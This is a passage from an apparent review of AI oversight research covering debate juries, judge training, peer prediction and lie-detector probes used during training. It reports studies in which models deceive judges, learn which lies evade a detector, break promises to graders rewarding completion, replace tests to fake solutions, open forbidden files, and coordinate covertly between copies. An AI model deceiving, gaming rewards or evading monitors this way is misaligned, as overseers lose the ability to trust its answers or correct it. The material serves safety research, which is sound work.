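Σ C(*N*,*k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *N*. The table below compares independent jurors with jurors who share a misconception. Every juror is right 60% of the time overall. With the misconception, jurors are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth.

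| Jurors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception | Majority right on the affected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | under 0.1% |

With the misconception, accuracy can't rise above 80%, however large the jury. If the jurors made all their mistakes together, it would stay at 60%.

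The last column matters most for training because debaters choose their own arguments. A debater that learns to steer every dispute towards the misconception fools a single juror 80% of the time and a jury of 25 almost always, so the larger jury rewards deception more reliably than one person would.

Jurors in a debate are unlikely to be fully independent, because they all read the same transcript, written by the same two debaters. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on a blockchain, lists common misinformation, professional bias and evidence shaped by a single party among the causes of correlated errors.

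*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises a theoretical paper on this problem by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to the summary, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. Adding more jurors who share a bias would not help, because their votes would preserve it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also think it is crucial to test a jury on the worst claims a debater could reach, since its performance on average claims can look reassuring.

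The experiments by Carro and colleagues with model juries fit this argument. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the rules required a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Correct answers did better in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. Outnumbered judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one 27.8% of the time, and gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time. Carro and colleagues did not test having different models vote without discussion, which would be the most direct test of a diverse jury.

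Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible juries of three from the five best small language models in its comparison, on the task of deciding whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. The paper gives the variance of a jury's average error as

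(1/*K*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*],

where *K* is the number of judges, *ε* is each judge's error rate and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, no jury can reduce this variance by more than five independent judges would. A developer could try to pick judges whose errors don't overlap, but *SLMJury* points out that this requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, and nobody has that information once the judges are in use.

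### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

A 2025 proposal assumes that people will make systematic errors and changes the rules so that a winning argument can't depend on a few of their answers. It starts from an imagined procedure that would reach a safe conclusion by asking a person a very large number of small questions. Asking them all would be impractical, so a debate selects the ones that matter. The proposal treats the person as a function that takes a question and returns a partly random answer. Asking the same question several times corrects for the randomness. If the person is systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

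The central assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution, though nobody knows which ones. As a new move, the critic can choose a rule before the debate that marks up to a share *ε* of the distribution. Whenever the human is asked a marked question, the critic may replace the answer with any answer it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win at equilibrium only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

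For example, suppose the distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, so the critic can replace ten answers. The critic can defeat an argument that needs all its answers to be yes by changing one to no. But it can't defeat an argument that needs a majority of 99 answers and has 66 in its favour, because it would have to change 17.

A list of marked questions would be far too long to write down in a realistic debate. The proposal gets around this with the same trick as cross-examination:

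1. The critic reads the question under debate, and the developer saves a copy of it at that point.
2. The copy can say of any question whether it would mark it. The developer resets the copy each time, so its answers can't depend on earlier ones.
3. The developer puts random questions from the distribution to the copy, to check that it doesn't mark too many.
4. The debate goes ahead, and the critic may replace the human's answer to any question that the copy marks.

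The copy has to predict which human answers might be wrong before it has seen any of the argument, which could be very hard. Making its choices gradually during the debate might help, but different branches can include overlapping questions, and it is unclear how to divide the limit among them.

The choice of question distribution is a deeper problem. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could learn to ask questions almost entirely from that 1%. A developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but can't tell from this how often people answer them correctly.

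A broad distribution can also make the rule too strict. If it contained a million questions instead of 1,000, the same 1% limit would let the critic replace 10,000 answers, including all 99 in the example, and the proposer would lose even though it was right. One reader of the proposal similarly objected that almost any specific question depends on a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

There is also no reliable way to set *ε*. Teams of experts with plenty of time could check a sample of answers, if the developer knew which distribution to sample from. Another suggestion is to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would set *ε* based on the system's usefulness, and the value might not cover the errors people actually make. The proposal includes no experiments.

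*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to improve on prover–estimator debate. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second can either pick a subclaim to continue with or win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the first debater says that 50 of 99 published papers support a claim, one mistake would overturn the majority, so the argument loses. If it says that two thirds support the claim and the claim is false, at least a quarter of those papers must not support it. The second debater can then find a lie at least one time in four by picking one of them at random.

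With five rounds of splitting, the chance of following lies through every round is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 repetitions would catch a dishonest debater 95% of the time, whereas checking every branch would require examining more than nine billion subclaims. Unlike in prover–estimator debate, this guarantee holds for each individual question, and honest play is best whatever the opponent does.

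The proofs still treat the human's final answers as the truth, so a systematic error in those answers would reward the wrong side. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Further progress would require knowing something about how human judgement works, such as which kinds of question people tend to get wrong.

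### Training the judge

A model judge can learn from its mistakes, as the verifiers trained on sneaky solutions did. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes a plan to train the judge alongside the debaters on questions with known answers, so that it learns which norms of argument lead it to correct verdicts. The judge may also leave a debate undecided when neither side makes a clear case, so that it doesn't have to guess about obfuscated arguments.

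In the first test, training raised the judge's accuracy on held-out questions by almost five points. Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it the arguments. Its accuracy went from 67.2% to 67.0%, so the judge that saw the arguments had learned something about evaluating them and hadn't just picked up hints from the wording of the questions. That judge was also less easily swayed when one debater was stronger, though the difference in strength still mattered a great deal.

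The known answers came from a reading test. For harder subjects, the plan would use either questions with definite answers or a large set of labels from human experts. Expert labels would pass on any systematic errors the experts share. And developers most need debate in subjects where even experts can't supply reliable labels.

The plan therefore depends on whether a judge's skill carries over to new tasks. Radhakrishnan proposes to train the judge on several tasks, freeze it, and then train a fresh debater against it on a task the judge has never seen. The researchers would know the answers to the new task but use them only to check the judge's verdicts. If the judge stayed accurate while the debater improved, that would be good evidence that the skill transfers. The 2023 update reports no such test.

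A 2026 experiment with images compared frozen and trained judges more closely. In its version of the pixel game from "AI safety via debate", the judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 squares. A search program chose the squares, so no debater was trained. In consultancy, one player named what the image showed and picked all four squares. In debate, an opponent picked two of the four.

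The frozen judge had learned from randomly chosen squares. The researchers varied how hard the players searched, from choosing squares at random to finding the best possible move. As the consultant searched harder, its answers became 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate on all six sets of images. In debate, accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting level. But debate never beat the average of the judge's verdicts over random squares by more than three points, so the opponent mostly prevented judge hacking and added little information.

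After every game, the trained judge was updated using the true label and the squares that the players had just chosen against it. With this judge, debate no longer did better than consultancy. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see which digit the player had named, the player was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy, 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debates and 88.3% to 88.9% in four-turn debates. The judge had learned to accept the player's answer unless the squares showed it was false, which was enough to keep the player mostly honest.

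If the same holds for language models, some of debate's apparent benefit in experiments with frozen judges comes from protecting a judge that training could have made more robust. The result may not apply to language models, because debaters can't argue much with four squares of an image. In written debates, a critic can also do some of the judge's reasoning, for example by working out a counterexample. Human evaluators are also more like the frozen judge, because they can't retrain after each update to the debaters.

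What the judge trains to predict also matters. In one version, the researchers trained it only to say whether the player's answer was right. The judge's training score kept improving, but in ten of thirteen runs the player ended up right about 10% of the time, which is chance with ten possible answers. The judge probably learned that most answers were wrong and called every answer wrong, so the player got no more reward for right answers than for wrong ones. Judges in proposer–critic debates also decide whether one answer is correct, so a developer who trains such a judge should track the proposer's accuracy as well as the judge's.

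### How good the judge has to be

The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problems itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model acts as proposer and critic, and the weaker one acts as judge. The paper scores verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

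| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
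| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of its problems and did not. This may be because, with a critic present, gpt-oss-20B often summarised the debaters' claims instead of checking them (see the last column).

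The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge was in effect adopting the critic's opinion. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as accurate as the judge alone, so the judge had nothing to gain from adopting its opinion. The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, including the two that didn't benefit, so that ability isn't enough by itself.

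Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt halved the gain for the first pair in the table, to 7.3 points. Extra computing doesn't seem to explain the benefit, at least on code, where adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap.

These debates were not fully adversarial. The critic had not been trained to win and could agree with the proposer, and both could be right, so the critic's opinion alone was informative. A critic trained to get answers rejected, like the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment, may call every solution wrong. If 70% of the answers were correct, a critic that did this would have a macro-F1 of 0.23, and a judge that adopted its verdicts would do very badly. The judge would instead have to check the critic's specific objections, which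 is harder than the task in these tests.

### Hiding or rotating the judge

A debater that knows who is judging can more easily exploit that judge's weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues found that their late copy of o3 usually broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and usually kept it when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. El and Zou likewise found that different falsehoods worked on different simulated audiences.

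This suggests keeping the judge's identity from the debaters, or choosing a judge at random for each debate. Suppose there are five judges, each with a different weakness, and a trick that exploits one judge's weakness raises that judge's approval by 40 points but lowers each of the others' by 15. A debater that is told who is judging can pick the right trick and gain 40 points every time, whereas with a hidden judge any of the tricks loses an average of 4 points. But if three of the five judges share a weakness, the trick that exploits it gains 18 points on average even when the judge is hidden.

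Rotating judges therefore has the same limit as using a jury. It protects against weaknesses that few judges have, but the model can still learn to exploit those that most judges share, because it learns from the reward what works, even if it isn't told who is judging. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. kept the same judge throughout each run, so their results don't show how much rotation would help.

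Secrecy may also be hard to maintain. The models in Højmark et al. learned about their grader from invented memos and articles, so a model might learn about a real judge from published descriptions in its training data. It might also infer which judge it faces from the type of task or the prompt format, especially if each judge handles a different subject.

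## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction scores answers without a judge's verdict, whereas hidden and rotating judges still reward a model for being believed. Several models answer the same question separately, and each answer scores higher the more it helps another model, which can be much weaker, predict the others' answers.

The method comes from economics, where Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest feedback when nobody can check it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. In the paper's experiments, models wrote all the answers and made all the predictions, so the results provide little direct evidence about human evaluators.

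### Source, target and expert

In each round, the source is the model whose answer earns a score, and the target is the model whose answer has to be predicted. The expert makes the prediction. Despite its name, it can be the weakest model of the three. It estimates how likely the target's answer is, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

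With natural logarithms, a source that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50 scores about +0.69, and one that lowers it to 0.20 scores about −0.22. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's scores are added up. The rules also reward experts for giving accurate probabilities, but Qiu and colleagues did not train their experts.

Most answers in the experiments were several hundred words long. Before each prediction, the expert saw three earlier questions with the target's answers. When it was allowed to see the source, it also saw the source's answers to those questions. The researchers then calculated the probability that the expert gave to the target's exact text. In the paper's example, about a legal rule on evidence, one participant writes nonsense about a mind-reading specialist. Reading this lowers the expert's log-probability for another participant's answer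 from −309.0 to −325.4, so the nonsense scores −16.4. Because the probability covers every word, a source could presumably also gain by revealing how the other models usually phrase things.

### When honesty pays

Suppose two participants privately answer a yes-or-no question. Each is equally likely to believe yes or no, they agree 80% of the time, and the expert knows this. The source's average score depends on what they report:

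| Source reports | Target reports | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its real answer | Its real answer | +0.19 |
| Always yes | Its real answer | −0.22 |
| The opposite of its real answer | Its real answer | −0.64 |
| The opposite of its real answer | The opposite of its real answer | +0.19 |

A participant that lies alone misleads the expert about the target and receives a lower score as a result. Qiu and colleagues generalise this result in their first theorem. They assume that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant or expert a higher expected payoff. The average score for honest answers equals the information that one answer carries about the other, and distorting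 an answer cannot add information.

The theorem allows ties. In the table's last row, both participants lie and score the same as if both had been honest, because their answers still agree 80% of the time.

Models trained on different data won't share a prior. A second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as the participants' and experts' priors come from the same distribution and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, it is very likely that nobody can gain more than a small amount *ε* by lying. One term in the required group size is

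(16*L*/*ε*²) × log(*L*/*ε*² + 1/*δ*)

where *L* limits how far two members' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ, and *δ* is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. With *L* at 1, *ε* at 0.1 and *δ* at 5%, this term is about 7,700. The deception experiments used at most 16 participants and a handful of experts, so the theorem offers a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee those results.

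### Why an equilibrium doesn't guarantee honest training

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, training may not reach it, as Guan and Hou argued about prover–estimator debate. If most participants already tell the same lie, one that switches to the truth may lose reward, so training could keep them all lying.

In older versions of peer prediction, participants could sometimes earn at least as much when everyone gave uninformative answers (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). The theorem by Qiu and colleagues rules out a higher payoff for doing so, but it doesn't account for the effort of working out an answer. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* shows that if people paid to evaluate items can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as an item's label or picture, there will be equilibria in which nobody evaluates the item. Models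 might similarly coordinate on the answer that a question's wording suggests.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, several models built on different base models evaluate an answer and adjust their behaviour over repeated rounds. The method guarantees that each model's average shortfall against its benchmark strategy shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. But it does not train the models' weights, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

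### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could repair a model that had learned to deceive. They collected 37,079 questions from existing tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and asked for free-form answers. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. An expert model with only 135 million parameters then scored answers from several participants. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The original model had been right 50.8% of the time.

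| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of peer prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

According to the table, training recovered only a little over half of the lost truthfulness on average, though the paper's abstract says it recovered "most". Peer prediction with the tiny expert still worked better than the same training with pairs chosen by a model judge, even one with seven billion parameters.

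Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to optimisation pressure, but the test was mild because they chose all the pairs before training began. The model could learn from answers that already scored well, but it could not try new ones and find out which exploited the expert. Kenton and colleagues' proposer could, and without a critic it learned to hack the judge. Qiu and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can pick out better answers, but not that its scores would stay reliable in longer training.

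### Weak experts and much stronger deceivers

In separate tests without training, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. The researchers compared how well the scores and a model judge's ratings from 1 to 10 predicted which answers were honest.

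The judge's ratings were a worse guide than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and it still worked at a ratio of more than 100, though only one pairing tested had a ratio that large (the 27-billion-parameter participants with the smallest expert). Adding participants also helped, and groups of experts tended to do better than their best member.

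Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert works better because it has to rely on the source, so an honest answer makes its prediction much more accurate and a deceptive one makes it much less accurate. A strong expert can often work out the answer for itself, so the source's answer makes little difference to its prediction.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation less well. When one honest and one deceptive copy answered each question, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models:

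| Expert | Participants | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81% |
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% |

The best result came from an expert larger than the participants, and the worst from one less than half their size. Even in the best pairing, the deceptive answer did at least as well on about a fifth of the questions, so a reward based on a single question would often favour it.

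The scores also identified correct answers better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Across individual answers, scores from experts with three or seven billion parameters correlated negatively with correctness, while a judge with seven billion parameters did better than any of the experts. A developer with a reasonably strong and trustworthy judge might therefore be better off using the judge than these scores.

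In a more realistic test, the deceptive participant was the reading model from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people. Weak experts again distinguished it from an honest model.

### Related rewards in later experiments

No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published by early December 2026, but other researchers have trained models with related scores. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a peer prediction method from 2004. A model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and each time it also predicts how the rest of the group will answer. An answer receives a higher reward if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 60% say "true" when the typical prediction was 50%, "true" gets log(0.6/0.5), or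 about +0.18. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions.

After reinforcement learning with this reward, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This is a stronger test than fixed pairs, because the model produced new answers throughout training. But to improve, the model mostly had to stop abandoning answers it already believed. The reward encourages a model to report its beliefs, so it doesn't help when those beliefs are false.

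*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored each model's answer by how much it helped the same model predict a final answer written after reading all the others. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. However, the method trained models more on low-scoring answers than on high-scoring ones, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when models are rewarded for predicting their peers.

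### When most participants lie

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's. They used honest and deceptive versions of three models from different families, so that neither honest nor deceptive participants had a majority and the participants were less alike. Weak experts still did well, which suggests that the score measures more than resemblance.

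In a group of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the results were worse when more of the copies lied. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored below the honest copies, but liars scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when half the group lied. With three liars, the results were mixed, although switching from honesty to deception still lowered a copy's own score on average.

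These liars all received the same instruction to deceive, but each made up its false answer independently. If they had all told the same lie, each lie would have predicted the others much better, and the expert would probably have given them higher scores. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only a participant that lies alone. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, but the presenter calls this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

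Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz game in which copies found one another's forbidden answers by independently choosing the same page titles on a shared wiki. They did so more often in larger groups. Mixing two models reduced this coordination, which is a reason to draw participants from different developers.

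### Mistakes that models share

As with juries, different models can still make the same mistake. If most participants honestly give the same false answer, reading one of their answers helps the expert predict the rest, so the false answer scores well. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) points out that the information answers carry about each other can differ from the information they carry about the task.

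Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models won't necessarily solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models are wrong, the more accurate ones agree with each other more often.

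*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of a related method. The researchers asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions and chose the answer that was more common than the models had predicted. On a small set of very hard questions, the opposite of the chosen answer was right 80% of the time. The models were also better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth. The researchers did not test Qiu and colleagues' score, which draws on full explanations, but that score also depends on how well answers predict one another.

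Qiu and colleagues suspect that the result in general knowledge was poor because participants' priors differ more outside science and mathematics. Shared mistakes might instead explain it, but the researchers did not separately test questions on which most participants made the same mistake.

A developer could look for mistakes that models share by showing them outside evidence against their answers. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of unanimous answers were wrong on three sets of medical questions, and 79% were wrong on a harder set. After reading retrieved evidence against their answer, models on the three easier sets abandoned a wrong consensus 14% to 26.5% of the time and a correct one 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. This check can flag some false answers but misses most of them. It also needs sources that contain the relevant evidence.

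### True answers that few participants know

The slides by Qiu and colleagues include a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, not the obvious three, because following the curve adds an extra turn. The people who wrote this question for the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance test, also got it wrong.

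Suppose the expert expects 90% of participants to say three and 10% to say four. If it reads an answer of four, it raises the chance that another participant also says four to 30%. With these invented numbers, the source's scores are:

| Source says | Target says three | Target says four |
|---|---|---|
| Three | +0.02 | −0.25 |
| Four | −0.25 | +1.10 |

A participant that has worked out the right answer and expects 30% of the others to have done the same will score higher on average by saying four. If it expects fewer than about 17% to agree, it will score higher by saying three. The theorem rules out this second case by assuming a shared prior, which requires the participant to have the same expectations as the expert.

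The slides acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to report something if it knows that nobody else has related information. Their suggested remedy is again a group so large and varied that no participant can be sure that it alone has the information. Such a group would be hard to assemble for a model far ahead of every available peer, the case in which human evaluators most need help.

A full explanation might earn more reward than a bare answer, because a participant who explains why people are tempted to say three helps the expert predict the others' mistakes. But the participant could earn that extra reward by describing the tempting argument and leaving out the correction.

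Qiu and colleagues did find that larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, with 405 billion parameters ahead of 70 billion, and 70 billion ahead of 8 billion. This suggests that knowing more than its peers often raises a model's score. But these scores are averages over thousands of questions, and more than one model could presumably answer many of them. The paper has no separate results for questions that only one participant got right.

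## Using lie detectors during training

Peer prediction and debate score a model on what it writes, whereas a lie detector uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers record the activations for answers they know to be truthful or deceptive, then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A common kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is a lie.

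The developer chooses how high that probability must be for the detector to flag an answer. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers.

### Sending suspect answers to a careful reviewer

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with such a detector makes a model honest or teaches it to lie undetected. They assume that most human evaluators are cheap to employ but prefer a lie when they don't notice it. A few careful reviewers do notice lies, but they cost too much to check everything. The detector decides which answers they see:

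1. Careful reviewers label a small sample of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a lie detector on that sample.
3. The detector checks the remaining answers. Any answer that sets off the alarm goes to a careful reviewer, and ordinary evaluators judge the rest.
4. The developer trains the model on the resulting preferences.

Because a person checks every alarm, a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't penalise a truthful answer.

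A lie detector can save reviewers a lot of work when lies are rare. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies, and a rough detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the truthful answers. Finding enough lies to train the detector takes about 3,000 reviews, and checking the answers it flags takes another 15,000. If the reviewers instead checked 18,000 answers at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies.

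The experiment used a fixed rule in place of people for both kinds of evaluator. The rule relied on known labels from DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation contains background facts, a user's question, one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it happened.

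Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to build the detector, 5% for the final tests and the rest for training. They mainly trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with some runs on smaller Llama models.

### When lying stops paying

The rule assigned each answer a reward and converted the rewards into preferences. If *R*ₗ is the reward for the lie and *R*ₜ the reward for the truth, the chance that the evaluator prefers the lie is

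exp(*R*ₗ) / [exp(*R*ₗ) + exp(*R*ₜ)]

| Answer | Reward | Chance of being preferred to the truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | +2 | 73% |
| Truth | +1 | |
| Detected lie | −1 | 12% |

The paper gives the last figure as 5%, but its formula yields 12%. The 12% matches Cundy and Gleave's plain-language summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), in which evaluators prefer the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time. The formula gives 5% when a detected lie is compared with an undetected one.

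Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share *t* of its lies. Its average reward for lying is

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

The average reward for lying equals the reward for the truth when *t* is one third. A detector that catches 80% of lies brings the average down to −0.4, so random lying is a poor strategy. But a lie that reliably escapes detection still earns 2, twice as much as the truth, no matter how many other lies the detector catches. A model that can learn which lies escape can therefore still earn more by lying.

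### Exploration and the penalty for drifting

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from the scores they receive. It sampled eight answers to each question and compared their scores, which came from a reward model fitted to the simulated preferences. DPO is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from a fixed set of answers. In this case, they were the truthful and deceptive answers in the dataset, which other models had written.

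The results below come from three trained models, each tested on 100 questions. GPT-4o judged whether their answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

| Training | Lies caught by the detector used in training | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

In the on-policy runs, more than 85% of answers were deceptive when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, compared with fewer than 25% when it caught over 80%. Off-policy training kept the deception rate below 25% at realistic detection rates, and the rate never exceeded 65% even with much weaker detectors. The original Llama model already gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, which makes the 25% figure less impressive.

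Exploration explains much of the difference. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, evaluators prefer the lie in about 38% of pairs, so a model that copied the overall preference would mostly tell the truth. The on-policy model lied 93% of the time because it could try many answers to the same question and learn which lies scored well. The off-policy model saw one lie per question, so it could learn that evaluators usually prefer the truth but had little chance to learn which lies they would prefer.

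A high detection rate also leaves the reward model with fewer examples of undetected lies. At 70%, the detector misses roughly 17,500 of the 58,500 lies in the training data, compared with about 5,900 at 90%. With fewer examples, the reward model is worse at recognising which lies the detector will miss, so it can't steer the trained model towards them. When Cundy and Gleave used a more capable reward model, the detector had to catch more lies before training produced an honest model. A larger reward model might need fewer examples, although detectors also become more accurate on larger models.

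The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model. On-policy training maximised

reward − *β* × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising *β* from 0 to 0.5 cut deception from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. With one that caught about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. It works only if the original model is fairly honest, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models are using ever weaker penalties.

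They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies. Their own detector could do this while flagging about 1% of truthful answers, but its training data closely resembled the answers it checked. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) evaluates probes on ten datasets covering different types of deception, and its title is a warning against relying on a single detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and reports that their training data affects how well they separate lying from unrelated features of the text.

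Cundy and Gleave also tried removing the careful reviewer and treating every alarm as proof of a lie. In preliminary runs, this worked about as well at moderate detection rates and would save tens of thousands of reviews. But deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, possibly because the extra false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector.

### Detectors as penalties in 2026

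Later experiments used the detector's score directly in the reward. Their results differ sharply, and the difficulty of the honest task may be one reason.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pretend to solve by replacing the tests. They penalised answers flagged by either a probe or a model judge, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. Simulated monitors that made only random errors did as well or better, even at 70% accuracy, so a detector's accuracy before training can be as misleading as a judge's.

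In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had much better results with Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and was told not to open a file containing that target. Within ten updates of ordinary training, it was opening the file in every attempt. When the researchers used the model's internal representations to score prohibited actions and subtracted that score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it. Models trained this way also rarely opened a forbidden file in a chess task they had not trained on.

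Fel and colleagues' model had an easy alternative to cheating. The prompt gave a range for the target, and the target was always the lowest number in that range, so the model could score perfectly by learning this pattern. Wong and colleagues' model initially solved only about 20% of its programming problems. When they substituted easier problems, the model cheated in fewer runs, with or without a monitor. Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that if a model can earn its reward honestly, a detector only needs to make cheating less attractive than honesty, but it must be very robust if evading it is the only way to do well.

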